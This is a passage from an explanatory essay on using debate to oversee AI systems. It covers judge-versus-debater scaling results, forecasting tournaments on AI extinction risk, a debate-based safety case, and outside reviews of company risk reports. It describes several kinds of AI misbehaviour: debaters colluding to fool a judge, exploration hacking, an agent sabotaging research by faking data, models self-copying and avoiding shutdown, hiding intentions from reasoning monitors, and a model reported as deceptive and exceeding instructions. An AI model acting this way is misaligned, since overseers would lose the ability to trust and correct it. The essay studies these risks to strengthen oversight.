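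One example shows how a critic can win with bad reasoning. A program had to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. In one small case, the network is two points joined through a middle point, where the walk begins. The program's formula gives 6 steps, but the correct answer is 5. A weak criticism agreed with 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger one wrongly gave the answer as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

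In fact the answer is 5. One step takes the walk to one of the outer points. If it takes *E* more steps on average to reach the other, then

*E* = 1 + ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 + *E*),

because the walk returns to the middle and then has an even chance of reaching the new point or going back to the old one. This gives *E* = 4, and the first step makes 5. The program was wrong, so the judge reached the right verdict, but it accepted a false calculation on the way. It had to answer in a single word, without writing out any reasoning, and a confident wrong number might have persuaded it just as easily to reject a correct program.

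### How far behind the judge can be

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how success changes as the judge falls further behind the debaters. They gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater, on the scale used for chess players:

P(judge succeeds) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *J*)/400)),

where *D* is the debater's rating and *J* is the judge's. A judge with the same rating as the debater succeeds half the time, and one rated 400 points lower succeeds only about 9% of the time.

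They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but they weren't harder to judge when they debated. The researchers consider this promising for debate, but also say they would expect it when debaters oppose each other, presumably because a more capable debater faces a more capable opponent. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, while on a fourth neither rating changed much with general ability. In these experiments, then, weak judges reduced accuracy more than strong debaters did.

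A weak judge might do better with help from models in between. A trusted model would judge one slightly more capable than itself, which would then judge the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

Each extra step makes the gaps smaller but adds another chance to fail. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for a gap of 400 points in general ability, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. They estimated that debate would then succeed 51.7% of the time. Success rates were much lower for the other three games they studied, including 10% for spotting a hidden flaw that a model had planted in computer code. They expect all of these rates to fall further when the supervised models are stronger.

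Debate is the best of the four, but it would still fail almost half the time. The estimate depends on lines fitted to the results of AI judges, so it is weak evidence of how a human judge would perform. Kenton and colleagues found the same general pattern in training, where a weaker judge lost reliability sooner and needed an extra round of debate to compensate.

Engels and colleagues also assume that the two debaters really oppose each other, and they warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. In a debate about whether a model is safe to release, two copies of that model could both prefer the same verdict, whatever the reward for winning. A critic model from another developer would have less reason to cooperate, but it would need to be about as capable as the model it criticised.

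## What debates between people have done to beliefs about AI risk

When people argue about whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, no one can yet check who is right, and often no one is judging the debate. Some researchers therefore think the aim should be to find cruxes rather than pick a winner.

Public debates usually have a winner. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. About two thirds of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand and slightly fewer did afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won because the winner is the side that gains votes. This rule favours the side that starts behind, because it has more people to win over (in this case, two thirds of the audience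 rather than one third). The totals also don't show how many people switched in each direction.

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more careful format in 1967, later known as the "science court". Scientists on opposite sides of a technical dispute would argue before a panel of scientists from other fields. The panel would rule only on the facts, and elected officials would decide what to do. This still produces a verdict, but it separates disputes about facts from disputes about values.

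The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term "adversarial collaboration" for a method that doesn't require a verdict. Each side describes the other's view fairly, and the two agree in advance on what data would move them towards each other. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, a forum post, recommends the method for AI risk because opinion is so polarised. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock works, first ran a contest in which people had four months to persuade each other, and then tried a smaller adversarial collaboration on AI risk.

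### Four months of persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Of these, 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The experts studied various threats to humanity, including nuclear war and pandemics, so only some of them specialised in AI. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments.

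The organisers gave prizes for good written explanations, so people had a reason to share their best arguments. Paying for accuracy was harder on long-run questions, such as those about 2100, because the answers would come too late to award prizes. For these questions, the organisers instead rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. The idea is that someone who expects the others to think carefully will have to do the same. But the method can also reward people for knowing what their colleagues believe.

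The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views.

Karger and colleagues say this is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views instead of weighing it methodically, especially when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and that these people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

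The first observation is fairly weak evidence, because someone who sincerely expects the danger after 2030 would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for the century. The second is better evidence that worried people spend much of their time with others who agree with them. But the superforecasters also had blind spots, some of which have since become visible.

### What has happened since to the short-term forecasts

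By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of those 38 were about how well AI systems would do on hard tests. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
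| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long stories) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Parrish and colleagues used the QuALITY collection for their debate experiments. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated how quickly AI would progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters expected AI to reach the level of an Olympiad gold medal in 2035 and the experts expected 2030, but AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

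The rest of the results don't support the conclusion that the experts are also right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, such as cheap hydrogen from renewable electricity. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than always predicting no change, though taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy. Accuracy on the short-run questions was not associated with any particular view about the long-run risks.

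So a regulator can't settle the dispute by asking who has the better record. The records are also a poor measure of judgment about AI, because they include questions on hydrogen prices and bioweapons. A record on AI questions alone might be more useful, but four tests are too few. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

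### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the participants hadn't tried hard enough. Discussion had dwindled towards the end, and few of the experts seemed able to make the strongest case for worrying about AI. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the study at length. A peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), followed in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

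Eleven of the participants were sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and similar people who were likely to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of them.

The question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This strict definition excludes a disaster that killed billions of people but left the survivors able to rebuild.

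Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours. The sceptics questioned outside experts and read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous. Participants argued in an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for questions that might change their minds.

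The median sceptic started at 0.10% and finished at 0.12%. The median concerned participant started at 25% and finished at 20%.

The debate may have caused little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to how politicians or the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began, and governments had started talking about regulation. One of the other three had learned more about how often species died out after humans arose, which seems more like a result of the debate. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them, and their average actually fell, from 0.54% to 0.46%. No comparison group made the same forecasts without talking to opponents, so nobody can say how much of the concerned group's five-point fall would have happened anyway.

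The choice of participants also made convergence less likely. The sceptics had all taken part in the tournament, so the group consisted partly of people who were still unpersuaded after four months of argument.

### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the persistent gap. The first was that the two sides hadn't really engaged with each other. To check, they asked everyone at the end to list the three best arguments for each side.

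The lists matched fairly well. The sceptics said that extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for worry rests on theory. The concerned group attributed the same three arguments to them. Both groups said the concerned group's arguments were fast progress, the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want, and commercial pressure to cut corners.

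Several sceptics had argued that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to wipe people out. The concerned group's summary had no separate entry for this argument, though some members of the group mentioned doubts about very fast economic growth. Timing later turned out to be one of the biggest differences between the groups.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the problem. That seems about right, since repeating an argument accurately is easier than seeing why an intelligent person finds it convincing, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. But the evidence makes it hard to argue that another few weeks of explanation would have closed a gap of 20 percentage points.

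### How much a crux is worth

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, there should be cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would bring the groups together once they were known. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and set aside about an hour for each of four questions.

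For every question, participants said how likely the event was and what their forecast of catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues worked out the forecast for the case where it didn't happen. They give this example of a good crux. Someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. Their forecast would drop to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. These numbers fit together, because

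0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

The forecast will therefore fall by 18.8 points or rise by 4.7. The average size of the movement is

0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 ≈ 7.5 points.

If an oracle told the same person whether the catastrophe will happen, their forecast would move to 100% or to zero, an average change of 37.5 points. Measured by average change, the crux is worth a fifth as much as the oracle's answer. However, Rosenberg and colleagues put the value of a question like this at only about 5% of an oracle's.

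The difference comes from what they measure. They use a logarithmic scale because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Their published figures match the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory,

U(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*),

which is highest when *p* is 50% and zero when *p* is 0 or 100%. The *value of information* is the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce this uncertainty:

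U(25%) − [0.2 × U(6.2%) + 0.8 × U(29.7%)] = 0.2442 − 0.2315 = 0.0127.

Learning the true answer would remove all 0.2442 of the uncertainty, so the crux removes about 5% of it on average. Four times out of five, the event doesn't happen and the person ends up slightly less sure than before.

By the same measure, a sceptic's crux can be more informative than it looks. Suppose a sceptic's forecast is 1%, and it would rise to 3.37% if an event with a 20% chance happens and fall to 0.41% if it doesn't. On average, learning whether the event happens would move the forecast by less than one percentage point but remove nearly a tenth of the sceptic's uncertainty.

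Both examples represent the median participant's own best question. Each person's best question was the highest-scoring of more than 30, and most of the scores were based on ten minutes' thought, so some of the top scores were probably high by luck. No single question did as well for a whole group. The best one for the concerned group removed 2.4% of the median participant's uncertainty, and the best one for the sceptics removed 1.2%.

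### The question that would bring them closest

A question can be informative to both sides without making them agree. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated a *value of discrimination* for each of the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. It measures how much the pair's disagreement should shrink once they know the answer.

The best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off in the outside world. That count combines two versions of the question. The runner-up was the best crux for only seven pairs. Rosenberg and colleagues show the calculation for a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

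| | Chance that METR finds this | Forecast of catastrophe now | If METR finds it | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

They are 22.7 points apart now. The gap would *widen* to about 30.3 points if METR found these abilities, because Yael would be much more worried and Blake would hardly react. It would narrow to 19.2 points if METR didn't find them. Combining Blake's and Yael's estimates gives a 22.2% chance of a positive finding, so the expected gap is

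0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points.

The best crux in the study would close about one point of a 23-point gap, or a little under 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues report 1.2 points and 5.35%. The percentage is correct on their logarithmic scale, but they seem to have got the 1.2 points by applying it to the 23-point gap, which is not on that scale.

This small number does not measure stubbornness, because people whose forecasts are consistent never expect new evidence to raise or lower them on average. If Yael expected the evidence to lower her forecast on average, she should lower it today. When she uses her own 31.5% instead of the combined estimate, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, so she expects no convergence. All the expected convergence comes from Blake, who thinks METR is less likely to find anything.

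Sceptics face a similar constraint. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%. So if two people start very far apart, there may be no event by 2030 that would bring them together and that both consider reasonably likely. Rosenberg and colleagues give an imaginary case that avoids this problem, though few of the real disagreements resembled it. Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both think catastrophe is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so finding out would resolve almost all of their disagreement.

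The median sceptic would have reacted more strongly than Blake to a finding by METR, raising their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But the median sceptic gave the finding a 1% chance, compared with 25% for the median concerned participant. Because these predictions differ so much and the answer should be known within a few years, the question is worth watching even if it doesn't bring many people closer to agreement.

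However, the result may be unclear. The question requires all three abilities, so a model that escapes a test environment but can't obtain money or computing power wouldn't be enough. Avoiding shutdown could mean keeping cheap copies on several cloud services or breaking into well-defended data centres. One concerned participant said their forecast "varies massively" depending on what counts. A sceptic pointed out that a model might have all three abilities "only barely", and that the finding would probably lead people to work harder on safety. Some concerned participants said the finding might reassure them, because it would show that the tests were working. As the evidence gets closer to the threshold, the two sides could shift to arguing about whether AI has crossed it.

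### Whose change of mind would count

The most informative question for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. For sceptics, it was whether the typical superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

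If the researchers changed their minds, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. This was also the question most likely to drive the groups apart. Sceptics gave the researchers only a 3% chance of changing their minds, and if they don't, the concerned group will become more worried.

Participants may have been deferring to their friends, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they took a friend's change of mind as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. Either explanation gives reason to doubt that a debate between strangers will move opinion. One respected member of a group who changes their mind might influence the group more than many good arguments from the other side. A regulator's panel might therefore also look at which debaters concede points against their own group's view.

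Beyond that, the two groups' lists of important questions barely overlapped, so evidence that would change one group's views would often not change the other's. Sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop technology that could kill everybody, and whether an AI would interfere in an election on its own initiative. The concerned group cared more about progress in making AI safe and about war between major powers.

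Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in each group said that neither American economic growth of at least 4% a year nor a law requiring companies to test AI systems before release would change their forecast. But a few of these questions may have failed because of their wording. For example, both groups cared whether AI systems tend to seek power whatever their goals are, but a question about four published demonstrations of this had no value because participants thought such papers would be easy to produce.

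Writing a test that both sides accept is therefore a large part of the work, and AI models might help with it. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI in a dispute between psychologists about whether members of minorities stand out to observers. The psychologists can test that question with an experiment. An AI assistant could perhaps help Blake and Yael agree on what "avoiding shutdown" means, but it couldn't give them an experiment that shows what will happen by 2100.

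### Where the gap comes from

The third explanation was that the groups had different expectations about the longer term. Here they agreed on more than the headline forecasts suggest.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
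| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The very bad outcomes in the third row include extinction, the loss of half the population, and widespread misery. The sceptics gave these outcomes a 30% chance, which someone who had heard only that they said 0.12% and the other group 20% would probably not guess. The sceptics mostly thought the danger would come later and be less likely to kill everyone.

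The table also rules out some explanations of the gap. The groups didn't disagree about whether very capable AI is coming this century. The original question's requirement of almost total extinction didn't matter much either, because the groups were still 31 points apart on the death of 60% of humanity. The remaining differences were about how soon AI would far surpass people in every respect, how often it would develop goals that lead to disaster, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

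The fourth explanation was that the groups have different worldviews. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to mammoths and other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived. They also differed in how far they trusted arguments with many steps. A sceptic would say that extinction requires a long series of things to go wrong, any of which might not. Yael, from the concerned group, said that avoiding extinction requires a long series of things to go right.

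Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate rules would reject both arguments as fragile, so someone would have to decide which side has the burden of proof. The two groups already disagreed about nearly the same question.

### Whether the debate failed

If its purpose was to bring the two groups to a shared estimate, the debate failed, and better conditions would be hard to design. The participants were able, patient and paid for their time, and moderators kept them civil. They had weeks to think, and the published report did not name them, so they could have changed their minds without public embarrassment. A hearing before a regulator would probably have none of these advantages, and its debaters would have jobs and reputations to protect.

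Karger and colleagues' explanation of the tournament could also apply here. People who look for confirmation will come out of 80 hours of argument with better reasons for what they already believed. This is more worrying because the superforecasters' belief that the world changes slowly had misled them about AI, as their poor forecasts of AI test results showed. A debate that worked well might have made them doubt that belief in 2022, before the results came in.

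Rosenberg and colleagues lean towards a different reading, in which the debate showed what the dispute was about. It ruled out several plausible explanations for the disagreement and showed that the groups agreed about the arrival of powerful AI. Koçak and colleagues' podcast analysis, in which most conflicts were over causes and forecasts, also supports this reading. If so, agreement was never a sensible test of whether the debate worked. Two people can both reason well and still disagree if they start with different assumptions about how the world works and no event before 2030 bears strongly on those assumptions.

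"Worldview" may just be a name for whatever disagreement is left when the other explanations have failed. The study has numbers for the first three explanations, but the fourth relies more on what participants wrote. Appealing to worldview could also become an excuse for ignoring evidence, because people can defend almost any forecast by saying it comes from their worldview.

The second reading still seems closer to the truth. Experts and superforecasters in the tournament often made similar predictions about the next few years while disagreeing about extinction, so they weren't simply refusing to accept the same facts. But the success is modest, because nobody knows whether any participant's forecast became more accurate, and the study can't show that mapping the disagreement leads to better decisions.

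We can infer little from either reading about a board member who hasn't made up their mind. The organisers of the Forecasting Research Institute's study chose people because they disagreed strongly, and asked whether they could persuade each other. They didn't test what an undecided person would conclude after reading the forum discussions. In the short experiments with AI debaters, people acted as judges, and about a quarter changed their verdicts within minutes, though they had much less at stake in those questions.

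Such a person might not need the two sides to agree on a probability. Many of the sceptics found their own forecasts worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy, because both are "too damn high". If the decision is whether to require better safety tests, the two groups may already agree, and a debate about the probability of extinction would not help with that decision.

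## Using debate to judge safety proposals and safety cases

A developer can train a model through debate and cite that training in a safety case as a reason to trust the model. Reviewers can also use debate to judge whether a safety case is sound, however the developer trained the model. Good results in training are weak evidence that debate will work for review, because a single mistake matters less among thousands of training verdicts than it does when a reviewer may give only one.

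### A safety case that relies on debate training

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model for its own AI research. One copy of the model answers researchers' questions and can't run code. Another copy, the agent, works in a data centre with no outside connection. Researchers send it a question, and it has perhaps 12 hours to do work that would take people one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. The safety case covers the agent, which might sabotage research, for example by faking data.

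The company has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play so well that neither could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. When they play that well, only a small share of the agent's answers are wrong.
3. That share stays below a limit, ε, while the company uses the agent.
4. An agent with that error rate can't do unacceptable harm.

Claim 1 needs a proof that good strategies exist using a realistic amount of computing power, signs that training has levelled off, and evidence against *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, Bob, the critic, might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. One possible test is to stop training Alice, who gives the answers, and train Bob further against her. If her score hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back.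 But nobody knows how to get reliable evidence of this kind, which Buhl and colleagues call "a major gap".

Debate is for questions whose answers people can't check, so the company has to defend claim 2 by comparing the real debate with an imaginary one that follows every possible argument and counterargument, with a judge ruling on each. The real debate must give nearly the same answers as the imaginary one, and the imaginary one must usually be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since proved the first condition for stable arguments with their prover-estimator debate.

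The second part is still open. Judges might share a bias that trial debates in mathematics wouldn't reveal. A debater might use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part wouldn't notice. Cross-examination catches this trick, but prover-estimator debate doesn't. Researchers also learn some things only from experience and may be unable to turn them into arguments.

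Claim 3 is simpler. The company has to show that it keeps putting every answer and action through debate, and that it retrains the model on the results often enough.

For claim 4, Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every mistake and ask how many the agent would need for sabotage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 10,000 actions in each run and that ε is 0.1%. It would then take about ten bad actions per run. If sabotage requires 50, one run is not enough, but five would be if the agent finds a way to continue the sabotage after each reset. The company would need experts to estimate how many bad actions sabotage really requires, and that number could fall as the agent improves.

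The finished paper also has to pass several debates about whether it contains false claims, though repeating a debate doesn't help if all the judges share a blind spot.

The 2026 experiments on training debaters bear mainly on claim 2. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that Alice stayed accurate for longer when she had a critic, which supports the claim that debate rewards right answers. But Bob learned to attack correct solutions, while the safety case requires a game in which honesty is the best strategy for both debaters. Alice also got about a quarter of new problems wrong. Those errors count under claim 2 even though most of them probably came from limited ability.

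Those experiments used an AI judge, mathematics problems and a simpler form of debate than the safety case relies on. They don't test claims 3 or 4. One result bears slightly on claim 1, because Alice stopped following an instruction to give wrong answers once training rewarded right ones. But training might work less well on a model that holds back for its own reasons.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". It also applies only where a few mistakes can't do much damage, which probably rules out the most dangerous systems. Even if every gap were closed, someone outside the company would still have to decide whether the four claims were true. That person could hold a debate about them, but would be judging a different kind of question from those in the experiments.

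### Why safety proposals are harder than test questions

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can check it. (Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend.) Some research aims to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test. Ordinary science is less clear-cut, but scientists can run new experiments or check the mathematics. People can't check "conceptual" research in either of these ways, so they can only think and argue about it. His examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future, and some political debate. He thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging such work, because they disagree about it for so long.

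A safety case combines claims that experiments can check to different degrees. Suppose a company reports that its model sabotaged 2 of 1,000 test tasks. An outsider with access can repeat the test. It is harder to know whether the test would have caught a model that recognised it as a test, but further experiments might help. The company then concludes that the overall risk is very low, and no experiment can confirm this before the company acts on it. Carlsmith describes any safety case as at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

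Even measurements can depend on conceptual work, because someone has to figure out what they measure. A reader gave an example in the LessWrong comments on Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Scientists had published two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemicals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. The reader thinks one of the figures measures something else, in which case repeating the experiments would only produce the same two figures. Carlsmith replied that people could still test this explanation once somebody had thought of it. Similarly, if a company's test really measures whether the model notices that it is being watched, repeating the test won't reveal the problem, but a debate can help if the critic thinks of that explanation.

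Carlsmith lists debate among the ways AI could help people evaluate research, but doubts that it can make up for missing expertise on the hardest questions. He imagines a large team of online workers evaluating a new result in string theory. Even if they divided up the work and listened to AI models argue about it, they probably still couldn't judge the result. He is more hopeful about using AI for alignment research that experiments can check, and then using that research to find better ways of judging the rest.

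Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more worried about this plan. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that AI research agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment research has no clear standard of success, and people make systematic errors when judging it. Three of the four authors also helped write the debate safety case, so they aren't hostile to the method.

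Judging what a critic *doesn't* say is another difficulty. In the same LessWrong discussion, the reader pointed out that when a model reports something missing from an analysis, people can usually check. If it reports that nothing is missing, they can't. How reassuring a critic's silence should be depends on how often the critic finds real errors. Suppose the judge starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a safety case contains a serious error, and the critic never raises false alarms. If the critic finds 80% of serious errors and reports none, the chance of an error falls to

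(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

Suppose a report has a 50% chance of containing an error. If a critic who catches only 30% of errors finds none, that chance falls only to 41%. Researchers could estimate the critic's success rate by planting errors in old reports. The estimate would probably be too high for conceptual errors, because researchers can plant only the kinds they have thought of.

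The experiments by Khan, Kenton, Elasky, Carro and their colleagues can't settle how well debate works on safety cases, because they tested it on stories, mathematics, programs and general science. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants did argue about AI risk, but there were no known correct answers to check their judgments against. Shi and colleagues had people judge whether models were lying or planning something unsafe, but without a debate.

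Carlsmith suggests tests that more closely resemble judging a safety case. Researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them unaided, and see whether debate helps. They could also ask models to forecast past events whose outcomes they haven't learned, or simulate a small society and have debaters argue about what it will do next. These would test judgement on conceptual questions with known answers, and an experiment that needs known answers can't get much closer to a safety case.

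### Reviews that already happen

Companies already collect objections to their safety arguments. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that other safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. In the notation that Buhl and colleagues borrow from safety engineering, a diagram links each claim to its evidence and records *defeaters*, which are statements that would undermine the evidence if true. For example, if the evidence is that judges did well in trial debates about mathematics, a defeater is that they would do worse on questions nobody can check. The developer has to explain how it has dealt with each defeater or why it doesn't matter.

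A list of defeaters gives a debate good places to start. But the people who make the case usually know it too well to see their own assumptions, and they have reasons to list objections they can answer. Buhl and colleagues chose their own objections and were unusually frank, leaving the evidence blank where they had none. A company with a product to release might be less frank. It could have an AI model write more objections, but a reviewer would need to know how often that model misses real flaws. A model from the same developer might also share the faults under review.

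Outside reviewers are better critics if they can see the evidence. For its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Bowman and colleagues then published that review alongside an internal one. For Opus 4.6, METR reviewed the sabotage report of 11 February 2026 and then a newer version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR (2026) expected the public report to follow the newer version. METR also reviewed the section on automated research twice, once as it stood on 27 April and once allowing for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

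The reports changed during review, though Anthropic might have made some of the changes anyway. METR still agreed with the conclusion about automated research. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, also mostly agreed with an OpenAI analysis. OpenAI had accidentally scored models on their written reasoning during training, which might have taught them to hide their intentions, and it argued that the damage was limited. Redwood published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* partly to try out this kind of review, and invited other companies to submit similar documents.

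Agreement from outsiders is reassuring if they would have objected to a bad argument. METR did criticise Anthropic's evidence, which suggests it would have objected. But outside review has mostly depended on the company's consent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have asked for an outside review of the August 2026 risk report, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so.

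METR has also tried writing the assessment itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. Writing the assessment lets the critic choose which questions to answer. The companies still controlled the evidence, although METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

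The procedure closest to a structured debate is one that OpenAI proposed on 28 September 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before anyone continues a major training run that uses reinforcement learning, and describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star". Bu Shuqing describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. After the training team writes its safety case, another staff member looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent that includes an independent view of the risk. The training team must reply. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can stop the run.

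The veto makes this panel more cautious than one that decides by majority vote. Suppose three leaders each have a 50% chance of rejecting a dangerous run and a 10% chance of rejecting a safe one, independently of each other. A veto would stop 87.5% of dangerous runs and 27% of safe ones, compared with 50% and 3% for a majority vote. Vetoes are sensible if an accident would do far more harm than a delay. They help less if the leaders all believe the same mistaken argument, or all want the run to go ahead.

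Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praised the proposal but wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes too. He also doubted that following the whole list would amount to a real safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. At about the same time, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model was more deceptive and tended to exceed its instructions. The tests came before the proposal, so the cancellation isn't evidence that written dissents work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

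A dissenting employee also has to keep working with the colleagues they disagreed with. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the three had mishandled sensitive information, that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and that it encouraged internal debate. Whoever is right, a company that wants honest dissents has to convince employees that it is safe to write them.

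In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will send a team of six for four months to test claims such as "Training did not incentivize subversion". OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its published reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz argues that this is less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised. Readers of these reports will know more than before, but will sometimes have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

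### One claim, argued through

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report claimed that there was very low risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Suppose Alice defends this claim and Bob attacks it. (The exchange is invented, but Bob's main objections come from METR's reviews.)

The organisers first ask what "very low" means. Alice says less than 1 in 1,000 over the period in which people use the model. This number is invented too, but Alice has to give one so that she can't later retreat to a weaker claim.

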